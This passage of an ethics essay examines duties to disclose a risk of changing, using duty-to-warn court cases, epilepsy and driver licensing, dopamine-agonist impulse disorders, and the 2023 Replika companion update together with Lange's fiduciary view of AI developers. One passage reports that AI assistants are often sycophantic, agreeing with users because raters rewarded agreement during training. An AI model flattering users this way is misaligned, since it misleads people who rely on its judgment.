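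Justice Tobriner's dissent in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (Supreme Court of California, 1980) describes a case in which the Veterans Administration found farm work for one of its hospital patients. It didn't tell the farmer that the patient had threatened to kill his own wife, so the farmer let him come and go as he liked after work. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. In 1967 a federal court held the Veterans Administration liable because it had not told the farmer to supervise the patient closely.

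The hospital should have told the farmer, but its silence wronged the wife. Even if the farmer had said he would rather not know about his workers' pasts, the hospital would still have owed her protection. Similarly, the treasurer may protect the members by telling the committee, but her duty is still to the members. If the committee listens but does nothing, she hasn't done what she owes the members, and the committee can't excuse her unless they have given it that power. Nor can the members excuse her from warning the builder, who is relying on what she told him about his payment.

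### When nobody knows who the victim will be

In *Thompson*, nobody could have named the victim beforehand. According to the complaint, Alameda County was holding a juvenile offender called James and knew he was likely to attack young children. He had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if he got out, but not which child. The county released him to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered Jonathan Thompson, who lived a few doors away.

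The court ruled five to two that Jonathan's parents could not sue. A statute protected the decision to release James, so the main question was whether the county should have warned anyone. Justice Richardson thought that telling the police would achieve little, because they had no duty to act and could not realistically escort James or every local child around the clock. Warning local parents would take up staff time, and the county would have to do the same for many other offenders. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and he expected the public to stop paying attention to so many warnings. He also thought James's mother was unlikely to tell her neighbours that her son might hurt their children. Richardson concluded that the county had a duty to warn only if the offender threatened a particular person, or a group whose members the county could identify and effectively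 warn.

Tobriner replied that the county had a duty of care to anyone it could foresee James hurting. Whether it could identify the child in advance affected only how it should carry out that duty. Even if it couldn't have usefully warned the neighbours, it could have warned James's mother, who might have watched him and kept him away from small children. Tobriner added that a doctor must warn a patient whose illness makes driving dangerous, and said it would be absurd if the doctor owed this duty only to pedestrians he could identify beforehand.

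Richardson answered that only minute-by-minute supervision could have prevented the murder, and that it was speculation to suppose the mother would have provided it. It is reasonable to doubt, as he did, that telling her would have saved Jonathan. But that doubt is a poor reason for not telling her, since the county was already handing James over to her and could have mentioned the threat in a sentence.

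Tobriner has the stronger moral argument, because adding people to a group at risk doesn't reduce the expected harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an offender will kill one child. If he has named the child, that child's risk is 10%. If he might choose any of 200 children, each child's risk is one in 2,000, so each family has less reason to change its routine. But the expected number of deaths is 0.1 in both cases, and the offender's mother can prevent them equally well by keeping him indoors. The size of the group may therefore be a reason not to warn everyone in it, but not a reason to protect them less.

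A duty owed to a large group is also harder to waive. Although a club can vote to accept a risk to its savings, a parent cannot accept a risk on behalf of other people's children.

Radley and Felthous, in *How Specific Is the Specificity Rule in Duty to Warn or Protect*, observe that the identifiable-victim rule matters where warning the victim is the main or only precaution the law specifies. In a Pennsylvania case they discuss, Terrance Andrews, a psychiatric patient who lived in a block of forty flats in Pittsburgh, told his clinicians for months that he wanted to kill a "neighbor". In May 2008 he fatally stabbed Lisa Maas, a nineteen-year-old student who lived five doors away.

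In *Maas v. UPMC Presbyterian Shadyside* (2020), Justice Dougherty of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let a lawsuit by the victim's mother go ahead even though the patient, Andrews, had never named the victim. The lower courts thought his clinicians should have warned the twenty or so people on his floor. A dissenting justice wrote that the majority had extended this duty to everyone in the building, about eighty people, and that the disagreement showed how poorly the word "neighbor" identified anyone. *Maas v. UPMC* (2021), an article in the Pennsylvania Bar Association's journal, complains that therapists can now know the scope of their duty only in hindsight.

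The difference between twenty people and eighty matters little in practice, because a note under each door would reach either group. But the providers' lawyers argued that Andrews could have meant anyone on the block, and a note under each door would not have reached everyone there.

Andrews had told the people best placed to stop him. He repeatedly asked to return to supported housing. Four days before the killing he asked for a hospital bed, saying that he had stopped taking his medication, was hearing voices and was having homicidal thoughts. A case manager talked him out of it and sent him home with medication for agitation and the promise of a place in a care home within 36 hours. When the police arrested him he said, "I told people I was going to kill someone." It is hard to see what more a man in his condition could have done to warn anyone. A hospital bed would have protected all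 his neighbours without anyone having to work out which of them he meant.

In Washington State, the duty no longer depends on an identifiable victim. NWSidebar's *Mental Health Professionals Now Subject to Expanding Tort Liability* (2017) describes a man who killed his former girlfriend, one of her sons, and then himself. In nine years of treatment, he had told his psychiatrist about suicidal and homicidal thoughts but had never named either victim as a target. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, the Washington Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist had to take reasonable care to protect his patient's foreseeable victims. Mondaq's *Washington Supreme Court Issues Decision in Case Involving Liability of Mental Health* explains that the judges accepted that violence is very hard to predict and that confidentiality matters, but gave more weight to preventing attacks.

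Psychiatric News (2017) reports that the American Psychiatric Association and other groups had objected to a duty to the general public because they thought it would burden clinicians unfairly. They have a point, since a psychiatrist may have hundreds of patients and sees each for an hour at a time. An agent who may change has only herself to watch, so she can't claim the same burden when she doesn't know whom she might hurt.

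### Telling a licensing authority

Drivers with epilepsy can't name the people they endanger or warn them all. Even if Emil Decina had warned everybody in Buffalo about his seizures, they would still have had to use the streets. He needed to tell someone who could keep him from driving.

In Great Britain, drivers have to tell the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency about any medical condition that could affect their driving, including epilepsy. They can be fined up to £1,000 if they don't. The agency can refuse or withdraw a licence, or issue one for a short period. Someone with epilepsy usually has to go a year without a seizure before driving a car again. Doctors normally leave the reporting to their patients, but their professional guidance allows them to contact the agency if a patient keeps driving against advice.

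Reporting to an agency has several advantages over telling the public. Its staff can compare the driver's condition with a medical standard, so he doesn't have to decide for himself whether his risk is acceptable. They can also keep the information confidential. Like any warning, the record remains even if he later changes his mind.

But telling the agency doesn't replace telling other people. The agency may take weeks to reach a decision, and a friend who is about to get into his car needs to know tonight. Even if he has done his duty to report and the agency lets him keep his licence, he must still pull over when his hand starts to jerk. An authority also has to be able and willing to act. In *Thompson*, Richardson mentioned a California law that made people convicted of certain sex crimes tell the police where they lived, but didn't require the police to do more than keep the record.

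The British system has an obvious weakness because it depends on honesty from people who may lose their livelihood by being honest. Requiring doctors to report their patients would help, unless patients then hid their symptoms or avoided treatment. *Physicians' Warnings for Unfit Drivers and the Risk of Trauma from Road Crashes* (Redelmeier et al., 2012) studied this in Ontario, where doctors had to report unfit drivers to the licensing authority and the province paid them a fee for doing so. Among roughly 100,000 patients whom doctors had warned, the yearly rate of crashes that put the patient in hospital as an injured driver fell by about 45%, from 4.76 to 2.73 per 1,000. However, the patients went back less often to the doctors who had warned them, and more of them came to emergency departments with depression.

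The worry about treatment has some support, though patients who stop seeing one doctor may find another. The study also couldn't count people who never told any doctor about their blackouts because they feared a report. And crashes may have fallen partly because some patients became too sick to drive much. Even so, a fall of that size is a good reason to accept some damage to the doctor-patient relationship, particularly if doctors explain the rule before they ask about seizures.

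American courts disagree about whether doctors owe other road users a duty to tell patients when a medical condition makes it unsafe for them to drive. Cardi, in *A Pluralistic Analysis of the Therapist/Physician Duty to Warn Third Parties*, cites a California decision that allowed an injured person to sue a doctor for not telling a patient with uncontrolled diabetes not to drive. The Texas Supreme Court held that doctors do not owe third parties a duty to tell patients with epilepsy not to drive.

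### Privacy and the danger of stigma

The judges in *Tarasoff* said that a therapist should reveal a patient's threats only when necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly, protecting the patient's privacy as far as possible. An agent can follow the same rule when she discloses her own history. She should tell the people who need to know, leave out what they can't use, and prefer telling one person who can act to telling many who can only talk about it.

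Richardson rejected public warnings in *Thompson* partly because he thought they would stigmatize released offenders and make it harder for them to return to ordinary life. He also thought James's mother would share the disgrace. The same court, the Supreme Court of California, had faced a related problem in *Hayes v. State of California*, after somebody attacked two young men sleeping on a university beach in Santa Barbara in 1970 and killed one of them. Justice Clark refused to make public bodies put up signs wherever crimes had occurred, and compared such signs to a leper's bell.

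A general rule of disclosure would brand mostly harmless people. Richardson quoted a calculation about a test that is 95% accurate at picking out future killers, in a population where one person in a thousand will kill. If 100,000 people took the test, it would identify 95 of the 100 killers, but also 4,995 people who would never kill anyone. Richardson's source used these numbers to argue against locking people up, and Tobriner fairly objected that *Thompson* was not about committing anyone to an institution. A private warning to James's mother would also have harmed him far less than confinement. The calculation is a strong argument against publishing all 5,090 names, but it gives hardly any reason not to tell each person's doctor.

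Publicity may even increase the danger. Bachar cites research suggesting that laws on notifying the public about sex offenders may increase reoffending. One plausible explanation is that people who can't find work or housing have less to lose.

Bachar also recognises that people who have caused harm may have a legitimate interest in closure and redemption. This interest should grow as the evidence of danger weakens. A treasurer who last gambled fifteen years ago can reasonably treat her history as her own business, but one who relapsed in March can't. However private the information is, the agent must tell someone if that is the only reasonable way to protect the people she endangers.

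The treasurer's disclosure may expose other people too. If she tells the club that she once lost the family's savings, the members also learn something about her husband's finances. She can give up her own privacy but not his, so she should leave such details out unless the members need them.

### What the people she tells may have to do

Once the treasurer has told someone, that person also has to decide whether to speak. In *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, Bachar argues that American law should sometimes require informed bystanders to do so. An *informed bystander* is someone with credible private information about a harm that other people are likely to suffer. Her main example is an employer who finds that a man has been sexually abusing colleagues and lets him leave quietly for a new job, where nobody knows about the abuse.

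Bachar thinks that courts deciding whether to impose a duty to warn have implicitly looked for four things: expertise in recognising the danger, certainty about it, a burden of warning that is small compared with the harm, and a position of power or special capacity to act. She would drop the expertise requirement, because an employer who has investigated several complaints doesn't need a psychologist to see the pattern, but rumours would not be enough.

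She would impose a legal duty on what she calls *implicated* bystanders, such as a former employer or a spouse, whose position gives them a special ability to act. In her view, a colleague who merely knows about the abuse has at most a moral duty. The law should make that duty easier to carry out by protecting honest warnings from defamation claims. She exempts past victims from the legal duty.

One of Bachar's arguments appeals to self-interest. Everyone would want to hear about a danger like this, and passing on a warning is usually a small burden, so people have reason to accept a rule that requires it. She acknowledges a difficulty raised by the related duty to rescue. If only a few people in a town can swim, a duty to save the drowning burdens them alone, and they have no self-interested reason to agree to it. A bartender who hears everybody's secrets might make the same complaint about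 a duty to warn. Bachar's narrower proposal keeps the general rule that bystanders needn't act but extends the exception for special relationships. On this view, an informed bystander has such a relationship with the wrongdoer, or with a potential victim who depends on the bystander for the information.

Bachar argues that a bystander can have a duty to disclose even though the wrongdoer has one too, because the law often holds several people responsible for one injury. When the wrongdoer is a changing agent, the bystander's duty is also justified because, after the change, the bystander may be the only person who both knows about the danger and still wants to prevent it.

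The philosopher Kimberly Ferzan, whom Bachar discusses, doubts that *Tarasoff* should be extended to victims who know about a wrongdoer. The therapist in that case was a paid expert dealing with a mentally ill patient, whereas the victims in Ferzan's cases would have to warn others about an adult who is responsible for his wrongdoing. Bachar treats this as an objection to bystanders' duties as well. But the wrongdoer's ability to control himself does not reduce the danger to the next victim.

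Practical objections are harder to answer. If many people know, each may leave the warning to somebody else, which is one reason Bachar limits the legal duty to people in special positions. A bystander may also accuse the wrong person. To reduce that risk, Bachar suggests a confidential register that releases a name only after two separate complaints. This could work for serial abusers, but a treasurer who has confided a fear of relapsing has no victims yet, so the register would not release the name until two victims had complained.

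Trust matters too. Bachar thinks the case for a duty is stronger for people outside the professions, because requiring them to speak doesn't undermine confidence in therapists. But being able to confide in friends and family is also valuable. Suppose the treasurer tells her sister that she is tempted to bet again. If she expects her sister to ring the chairman at once, she may say nothing next time, and she will lose one of the people who help her stay away from the betting shop.

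Schwenkler and Bierson treat keeping a confidence as a constraint that only a serious enough cause can override. The sister can often avoid breaking the confidence by telling the treasurer to ring the bank and checking the next day that she did. If the treasurer refuses, the sister should speak to the chairman, and she shouldn't wait a day if the treasurer is already taking money out. In either case, telling her sister doesn't relieve the treasurer of responsibility for the problem, because she still controls the account.

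### The treasurer's husband, committee, members and bank

The treasurer's husband has his own claim to disclosure if they share a mortgage and a savings account, because a relapse could cost him his home. He can accept the risk to himself but not accept risk on the club's behalf. He is also likely to notice early if she starts to hide bank statements.

Bachar would count him as an implicated bystander. She cites *J.S. v. R.T.H.* (1998), in which a New Jersey court held that people must try to prevent sexual abuse by their spouse if they have special reason to know that it is likely and the victim is identifiable. Sexual abuse is a much more serious harm than the loss of a club's savings, and a 10% chance of a first theft is much weaker evidence than a record of repeated wrongdoing. So he has probably done enough if he makes sure she arranges the second signature. But he would be a poor choice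 as the only person to know, since he might keep quiet to spare the family a scandal.

The committee is the nearest thing the club has to a licensing authority. It can hear her in private, require two signatures whoever is treasurer, and keep the rule in force after she leaves. If she doesn't want to tell all of its members, she could confide in the chairman alone. Then if somebody proposes next year to save £200 by dropping the second signature, he can oppose it, even if she has come to support it. She should agree with him now on what he may reveal if the proposal looks likely to pass.

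The chairman can't simply keep her secret as a friend might, because the members elected him to look after the club. If she refuses a safeguard and the committee won't impose one, he should tell the members. The committee can choose among ordinary precautions on their behalf, but a 10% chance of losing £30,000 is too large a risk for it to accept without asking them, unless the club's rules clearly give it that authority.

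The members themselves need to hear from her if the money is going to stay unprotected, or if they are about to vote on removing the protection. Like the builder, they need to know how recently and how often she has relapsed, but not what it did to her marriage. A majority can then accept the risk even if some members object, because they all joined a club that decides by vote what to do with its money. Members who object and lose the vote still have a complaint if she told them less than they needed to know.

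The bank is best placed to enforce the safeguard, even though it needs to know less than anyone else. It can act without her history as long as it has a valid instruction from the club, including a rule that she can't cancel the arrangement by herself. If a clerk tells her that a small club hardly needs two signatures, her obligations remain, because the money isn't the clerk's.

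## When someone else controls the change

Until now the treasurer has known more than anyone else about how she might change. Suppose instead that she has never gambled and her doctor is about to prescribe ropinirole for restless legs syndrome. Ropinirole is a *dopamine agonist*, which means it mimics dopamine, a brain chemical that helps regulate movement and makes experiences feel rewarding. Doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or look for sex compulsively.

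Her doctor can know this before she takes the first tablet, while she may not know it even after she has started betting.

### How often the drugs change people

For years most of the evidence came from case reports and small samples. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they picked patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them to diagnose any current disorder. A manufacturer supported the work. The table gives the figures that MDedge reported when the team first presented them at a congress.

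| Current disorder | Patients taking a dopamine agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 17% | 7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The drugs can't explain every case, since 7% of the other patients also had a disorder. The two groups may also have differed from the start. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, a review of 349 studies, reports that younger patients run a higher risk. If doctors tend to give these drugs to younger patients, age accounts for part of the gap.

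Following patients over time gives better evidence. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists* describes a cohort study by Corvol and colleagues (2018). After five years, 51.5% of the patients who had taken a dopamine agonist had experienced at least one of these disorders, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. Higher doses were associated with more disorders, they went away when patients stopped taking the drug, and other Parkinson's drugs showed no such link. These findings make it hard to doubt that the drugs cause the change. The 51.5% is much higher than Weintraub's 17% at least partly because it includes anyone affected at any point in five years.

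*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a gap like Weintraub's in Luxembourg, where 15.4% of 253 patients on the drugs had impulse control problems, compared with 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. Researchers have studied people with restless legs much less. The BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges* (2025) cites an estimate from NICE, a health guidance body, that the drugs cause impulsive behaviour in 6% to 17% of those who take them for restless legs.

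### What the prescriber owes the patient

Twenty women who took these drugs for restless legs told the BBC that their doctors hadn't warned them. One of them, Claire, found that ropinirole worked very well at first. After a year or so she began leaving home in the early hours to look for sex with strangers, although she had a partner. She took years to connect this with her tablets, and the urges disappeared almost as soon as she stopped taking them. Another woman, Sue, says doctors gave her two of these drugs without a warning, the second after she had mentioned her recent gambling. She ran up debts of £80,000.

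These women spoke to a journalist because things had gone badly wrong, so their stories can't show how often doctors say nothing. Swedish researchers Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson’s disease*. They wrote to 170 patients who had reported such behaviour to a national register, and analysed 43 replies. A third of these respondents said staff had told them about the risk when treatment began, and another 16% said they heard about it later. Only 14% said staff had ever asked whether they had symptoms, and 35% said the subject had never come up.

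That is a small group relying on memory, but the hospital's records also suggest that staff missed a lot. The problem was missing from the records of 124 of 170 patients, although all of them had reported it to the register.

Any doctor owes a patient the facts she needs to decide whether to take a drug. The treasurer's doctor has a further reason to speak, because the club's protection depends on what he tells her. He doesn't know that she looks after other people's money, and even if he did, he couldn't discuss her prescription with the chairman. She knows which accounts she can access, but she doesn't know that she might soon want to empty one.

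Suppose an ordinary treasurer has a 1% chance of taking the money each year, and the drug raises her chance to 3%. The members' expected loss then rises from £300 a year to £900. If her doctor tells her about the risk, she can arrange a second signature for £200 a year and cut the expected loss to £90. The warning takes the doctor a minute and saves the members, whom he will never meet, a net £610 a year.

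He can't do it all in the first minute, though. Claire's urges began about a year into her treatment, and by then a patient may have forgotten the conversation and thrown away the leaflet. If he asks at every appointment whether she has been betting or spending more than she used to, she doesn't have to remember the warning or work out for herself that the drug is the cause. He had a particular reason to ask Sue.

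The warning must also describe the change well enough for a patient to recognise it. The BBC found that the ropinirole leaflet mentions changes in sexual interest five times, mostly as an increase in strength or frequency. Valerie Voon, a neuropsychiatrist at Cambridge, thinks doctors should warn specifically about risky sexual behaviour and screen for it. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, replied that such impulses vary and that the leaflet includes a general warning about harmful activities. That is true, but a woman who reads about increased libido may not connect the leaflet with finding herself walking the streets at three in the morning.

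Some leaflets also understated the risk, implying that fewer than one patient in 100 had these side effects, according to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson’s* (2026). The MHRA has agreed to call the side effects "common" and is reviewing the warnings for eight drugs. Patient Safety Learning's *Drug warnings review after some patients 'misled' over impulsive behaviour side effects* puts the true figure for people with Parkinson's at one in six. The difference matters to a patient's family as well as to her, because if she believes the risk is below 1%, she can reasonably decide not to worry her husband with it.

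A doctor might fear that a frank warning will scare people away from a drug that helps them. GSK, which makes ropinirole, says the drug works and that doctors have prescribed it for more than 17 million treatments. For a patient whose Parkinson's makes it hard to get out of a chair, a one-in-six chance of a side effect that ends when she stops the drug may be well worth taking. But the decision is hers, and she may prefer another Parkinson's drug, since others don't seem to carry the risk.

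Sometimes the manufacturer knows more than the doctor. The BBC obtained a GSK report from 2003 about two men whose behaviour had changed on ropinirole. One of them, aged 63, had sexually assaulted a seven-year-old girl and was sentenced to prison. His libido had risen sharply from the start of treatment, and the problem went away when his doctors lowered the dose. Four patients who sued GSK in 2011 complained that its product literature contained no warning about such behaviour until March 2007. GSK settled without admitting liability. It says it shared the 2003 findings with health authorities and that later updates to the prescribing information drew on them.

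Two cases can't show how often a drug causes an effect. But the harm to the girl was terrible, and a one-sentence warning to doctors would have taken very little effort, so under Learned Hand's test even a small chance that the drug was responsible justified writing it. Doctors who knew what to look for could also have reported further cases sooner.

### What the patient owes her family

A patient whom nobody has warned can't owe her family precautions against the drug, but she may still owe them the truth about what she is doing. Sue didn't know why she was gambling, but she presumably knew she was losing money. Her ignorance excuses her for not protecting the family's savings before she started, and shame and compulsion partly excuse staying silent afterwards. Claire said of her own state that "there remains an element in your head that knows what you're doing is wrong," which suggests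 how hard it would have been to speak up.

The doctor's warning gives the treasurer specific evidence about how she may behave in the future, even though she has never placed a bet. She can easily protect her husband that same week, for example by moving their savings to an account that needs both signatures and having the bank message him about any large payment. She should do this before she takes the first tablet, while she still has no wish to hide anything from him.

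Heavier precautions can wait for signs of trouble. It would be absurd for every man on ropinirole to avoid children from the day he fills the prescription. But if the man in GSK's report had known what a sudden rise in libido could mean, he would have had a duty to ring his doctor as soon as he noticed it, and to stay away from children at the first hint of an interest in them. The girl couldn't protect herself, and nobody had told her parents anything.

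Reporting the first signs is a burden because the doctor may well cut the dose of a drug that is working. In the study by Wolfschlag and colleagues, only about half of the patients had told the staff. A patient may understandably keep quiet so she can go on walking comfortably, but if she stays on the full dose, she must strengthen the safeguards.

### Whether relatives should know what to watch for

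European regulators think relatives should know about the effects ropinirole can have on behaviour. In new wording for the drug, published in 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks doctors to make both patients and carers aware that it can cause gambling, hypersexuality, compulsive spending, binge eating and aggression. The leaflet asks the patient to tell her doctor if she or her family notices unusual urges that she can't resist and that could harm her or others.

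Relatives have the great advantage of remembering what the patient used to be like. GoTranscript's *Calls grow to update UK warnings on dopamine drugs*, a transcript of a broadcast, portrays a father called Bill as "incredibly straight-laced" and averse to risk. When a man like that starts gambling, his son can recognise the side effect if he knows about it. Otherwise, he may put the gambling down to age, or to a side of his father he had never seen.

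Still, relatives miss a good deal. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, gave the same questionnaires to 42 Scandinavian patients on dopamine agonists and to a carer each had chosen, usually a partner or close relative. On the main questionnaire, five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder, but the carers' answers identified only two of them. The three they missed had all reported compulsive sexual behaviour. One carer reported a problem that the patient's own answers didn't reveal.

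An earlier Swiss study of 64 patients found the opposite, with carers reporting more hypersexuality than patients did. Staubo and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Swiss patients had been ill for longer, or because people have since become more aware of the problem. Neither sample is large enough to show whether patients or carers are generally the better judges. Asking both is sensible, because in the Scandinavian group it would have identified six people, compared with five from asking only patients and three from asking only carers. Some patients live alone, so there is nobody else to ask.

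The doctor shouldn't go behind the patient's back. He can invite her to bring her husband to the appointment and describe the side effect to them both, which reveals only her prescription. She and her husband can then agree that he will ring the clinic if he is worried, even if she later tells him not to. The clinic has to take the call seriously, unlike the Dutch team that told a patient's sister that nothing was wrong.

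If she doesn't want her husband to know about the drug at all, the doctor will normally have to respect that. She still has to protect their savings in some other way, knowing that nobody at home will be watching.

### The Replika update

The treasurer can at least ask her doctor what is happening to her. A company that runs an *AI companion*, a chatbot for friendship or romance, can change it overnight, and users may find out only when they next talk to it.

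On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered one such app, Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without telling them first. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February switch back.

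For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023. They used language models to classify the mood of each post and searched for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone".

| Reddit posts | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,072 | 9,721 |
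| Positive, per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative, per day | 23 | 141 |
| Mentioning a mental health problem | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts hadn't risen in the same weeks of 2022, and it didn't rise after a different Replika update that June. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts the software had classified as sad and found that in 60 of them, the writer linked their sadness to changes in the companion. So the update very probably caused most of the unhappiness on the forums.

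It is less clear how much the change harmed people's health. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is correlational. Sixty-three posts out of almost ten thousand is a small number, nobody can be diagnosed from a phrase search, and people who post about their companions on Reddit are probably more attached to them than most users. The fivefold rise is a reason to worry about some users, but it can't be used to estimate how many became ill.

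The team then ran an experiment in which 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, others that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. On a 100-point scale of how much they would mourn, users with a cold companion averaged 51 if they couldn't go back and 39 if they could. For an unchanged companion, the averages were 8 and 16, perhaps because offering a way back made people suspect that something had changed.

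Being able to undo a change therefore seems to help, but not to make up for it. Even an improvement can upset people. In another experiment, with 302 users, the average was 14 when a companion had not changed and 21 when it had become better at understanding language. The average was 40 when it had become able to talk to thousands of people at once and to be "in love" with over 600 of them. A developer who looks only at technical quality will miss these reactions.

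None of these experiments tested whether advance notice would have made the change easier to bear. Notice would still have been useful for practical reasons. Replika sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99, and erotic role play was part of what subscribers paid for. Anyone who bought one on 2 February would surely have wanted to know about the coming change first.

### Candour about changes

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers owe users this kind of information because developers are the users' *fiduciaries*. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to use their judgment for another person's benefit, as a trustee does when managing an orphan's inheritance. Developers control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users can't inspect or supervise those choices and come to rely on the assistant over months.

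Great power over someone's life isn't quite enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since employers have that power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks the developer takes on the role by designing an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on it. That is an undertaking even if the terms of service deny it. A general-purpose assistant can count too, if somebody has used it for months and trusted it with personal details.

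He derives four duties from this. *Loyalty* requires the developer to put the user's interests ahead of its own. *Care* requires it to make informed judgments, which includes finding out about harms that users can't see. *Good faith* limits the purposes for which it may use its power, and *candour* requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

The duty of care would also apply to the doctors who never asked their patients about gambling. If a companion encourages a user's delusions a little more each week, no single conversation would alarm her, but the developer could detect the pattern across many users. Lange says that a developer who could look for such patterns and doesn't is already in breach, whether or not anyone is harmed. He admits that looking gives the developer still more power over users, because it has to observe them more closely.

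A developer owes users candour before anything changes. Replika's maker advertised a companion that was "Always here to listen and talk", but kept the power to alter it or close it down. On Lange's account, a developer misleads users if its product expresses a commitment that the developer won't stand behind, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The developer should either tone down the product or be ready to keep the commitment. Scanlon's duty to take care over the expectations one creates would require much the same.

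A company could instead say in its terms of service that it may change the assistant at any time. Lange thinks this isn't enough because a user who agrees to one version hasn't agreed to whatever replaces it. If she keeps using the assistant without being told that the developer has changed it, she isn't choosing the new version in the way she chose the old one. Such a statement is also too vague to act on. It is like a treasurer saying that anybody might go wrong when she already has a date in mind for emptying the account. By the time a developer schedules an update, it knows roughly what will change and when, and users need that information.

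Lange gives another reason, which concerns the assistant's lasting tendencies. Many assistants are *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with the user, partly because human raters rewarded agreement during training. A developer can warn people about this when they sign up, but they will forget the warning or assume that the assistant is right to agree with them this time. Lange concludes that the developer must also make the assistant candid in conversation, so that it can tell a user that her business plan has a flaw.

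He asks developers to announce changes in advance, give reasons that users can understand, let people keep their conversation history where possible, and allow them time to leave. Deciding which changes count as material is difficult. Developers revise their systems all the time, and if they announced every adjustment, users would stop reading the announcements. Notice seems worth giving when it might lead a user to act differently, such as by cancelling a subscription or checking the assistant's work more carefully. Some changes can't wait. A company that finds swindlers exploiting its assistant shouldn't give them two weeks' warning, so it may have to tell users afterwards.

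### An announced change that still breaks faith

An honest announcement isn't always enough. In one of Lange's examples, a developer decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. It announces the change in advance and explains its reasons, even though it expects to lose business. But the update overrides the settings of some users who had set up the assistant to work with them in a particular way.

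Lange thinks the developer breaches good faith, because users signed up for an assistant and not for the developer's view of how they ought to live. This is so even though the developer has told users everything and isn't neglecting a known harm. Nor is it being disloyal, since it is acting against its own commercial interest. He compares it to a trustee who invests competently and profitably but chooses the investments to suit her own ideology. Even if the developer is right about what is good for users, they never authorised it to act on that judgment.

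This is persuasive when only someone's working preferences are at stake. It is harder to apply to a user who is becoming delusional and prefers an assistant that agrees with her. Lange would treat an established pattern of harm as a matter of care, so the developer may act. But he acknowledges that someone has to decide whether a user can't see what is happening to her or simply has a preference the developer dislikes, and that this will usually be the developer. He wants independent reviewers to check that judgment. The Dutch directives rely on an outside psychiatrist and a judge for a similar reason.

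The trustee comparison is also limited because an orphan owns the inheritance, while users don't own the assistant. It would be too much to ask a company to run every old version forever. Lange asks only for a stronger justification when a change rests on the developer's opinion of what is good for users, and for a setting that lets users choose where possible. Replika eventually did something close to this when it offered the old companion back to existing users, who, unlike people who joined later, had an earlier version to lose.

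Lange allows developers to make changes that the law requires, or that protect minors and other third parties, provided this is their real reason. Replika's removal of erotic role play may not qualify. The Italian order concerned Italians' data, but the company removed the feature for adults worldwide while also tightening its age checks. If those checks worked, it needed another reason to take the feature away from adults outside Italy. It may have had one, such as the fear that other regulators would follow Italy. Either way, it owed users a candid explanation of what it was doing and why.

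### Whether developers should count as fiduciaries

Lange's argument builds on Jack Balkin's proposal to treat digital companies in general as "information fiduciaries". Khan and Pozen criticised that idea in 2019. In Lange's summary, they objected that the companies have a conflict of interest built into their business, that nobody could enforce the duties on such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might get in the way of stronger measures. A legislature that believes a company already has to act in its users' interests may see less need to break the company up or ban what it does.

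He replies that his claim is narrower, covering only assistants that people come to rely on over time, not digital platforms in general. He asks for changes inside companies, such as separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and letting outsiders review the results. He proposes this in addition to regulation and competition policy.

The reply best answers the worry about the label, although he admits that developers might adopt a few of his measures and claim to have done enough. It is weaker on enforcement, because a company that dislikes an outside reviewer's findings can stop inviting the reviewer unless the law requires further reviews.

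Lange largely agrees with the critics about the conflict of interest. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from her advice, but a commercial assistant may be trained to increase a measure of how long people keep using it. Lange hopes engineers will find a way to separate that measure from the training. If they can't, he says, fiduciary principles require the developer to stop the conflicted activity. That would be drastic, and it is hard to imagine a company deciding to do it on its own.

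These objections weaken the case for a duty of loyalty much more than the case for a duty of candour. A developer that encourages people to organise their work or evenings around an assistant owes them notice of a major change for the same reason that the treasurer owes it to the builder. She should ring him before he turns down the other job, whether or not she is his fiduciary.

### What the system itself should disclose

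An assistant could tell users about its own changes, since it is already talking to them. When Replika companions answered "let's change the subject," users had to guess whether they had said something wrong. If the companions had told them that the company had removed the feature for everyone, fewer users would have felt personally rejected, and the company could have written that reply in an afternoon.

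In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, the AI company Anthropic asks Claude to be open with its "principals" about how it expects to behave. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use it.

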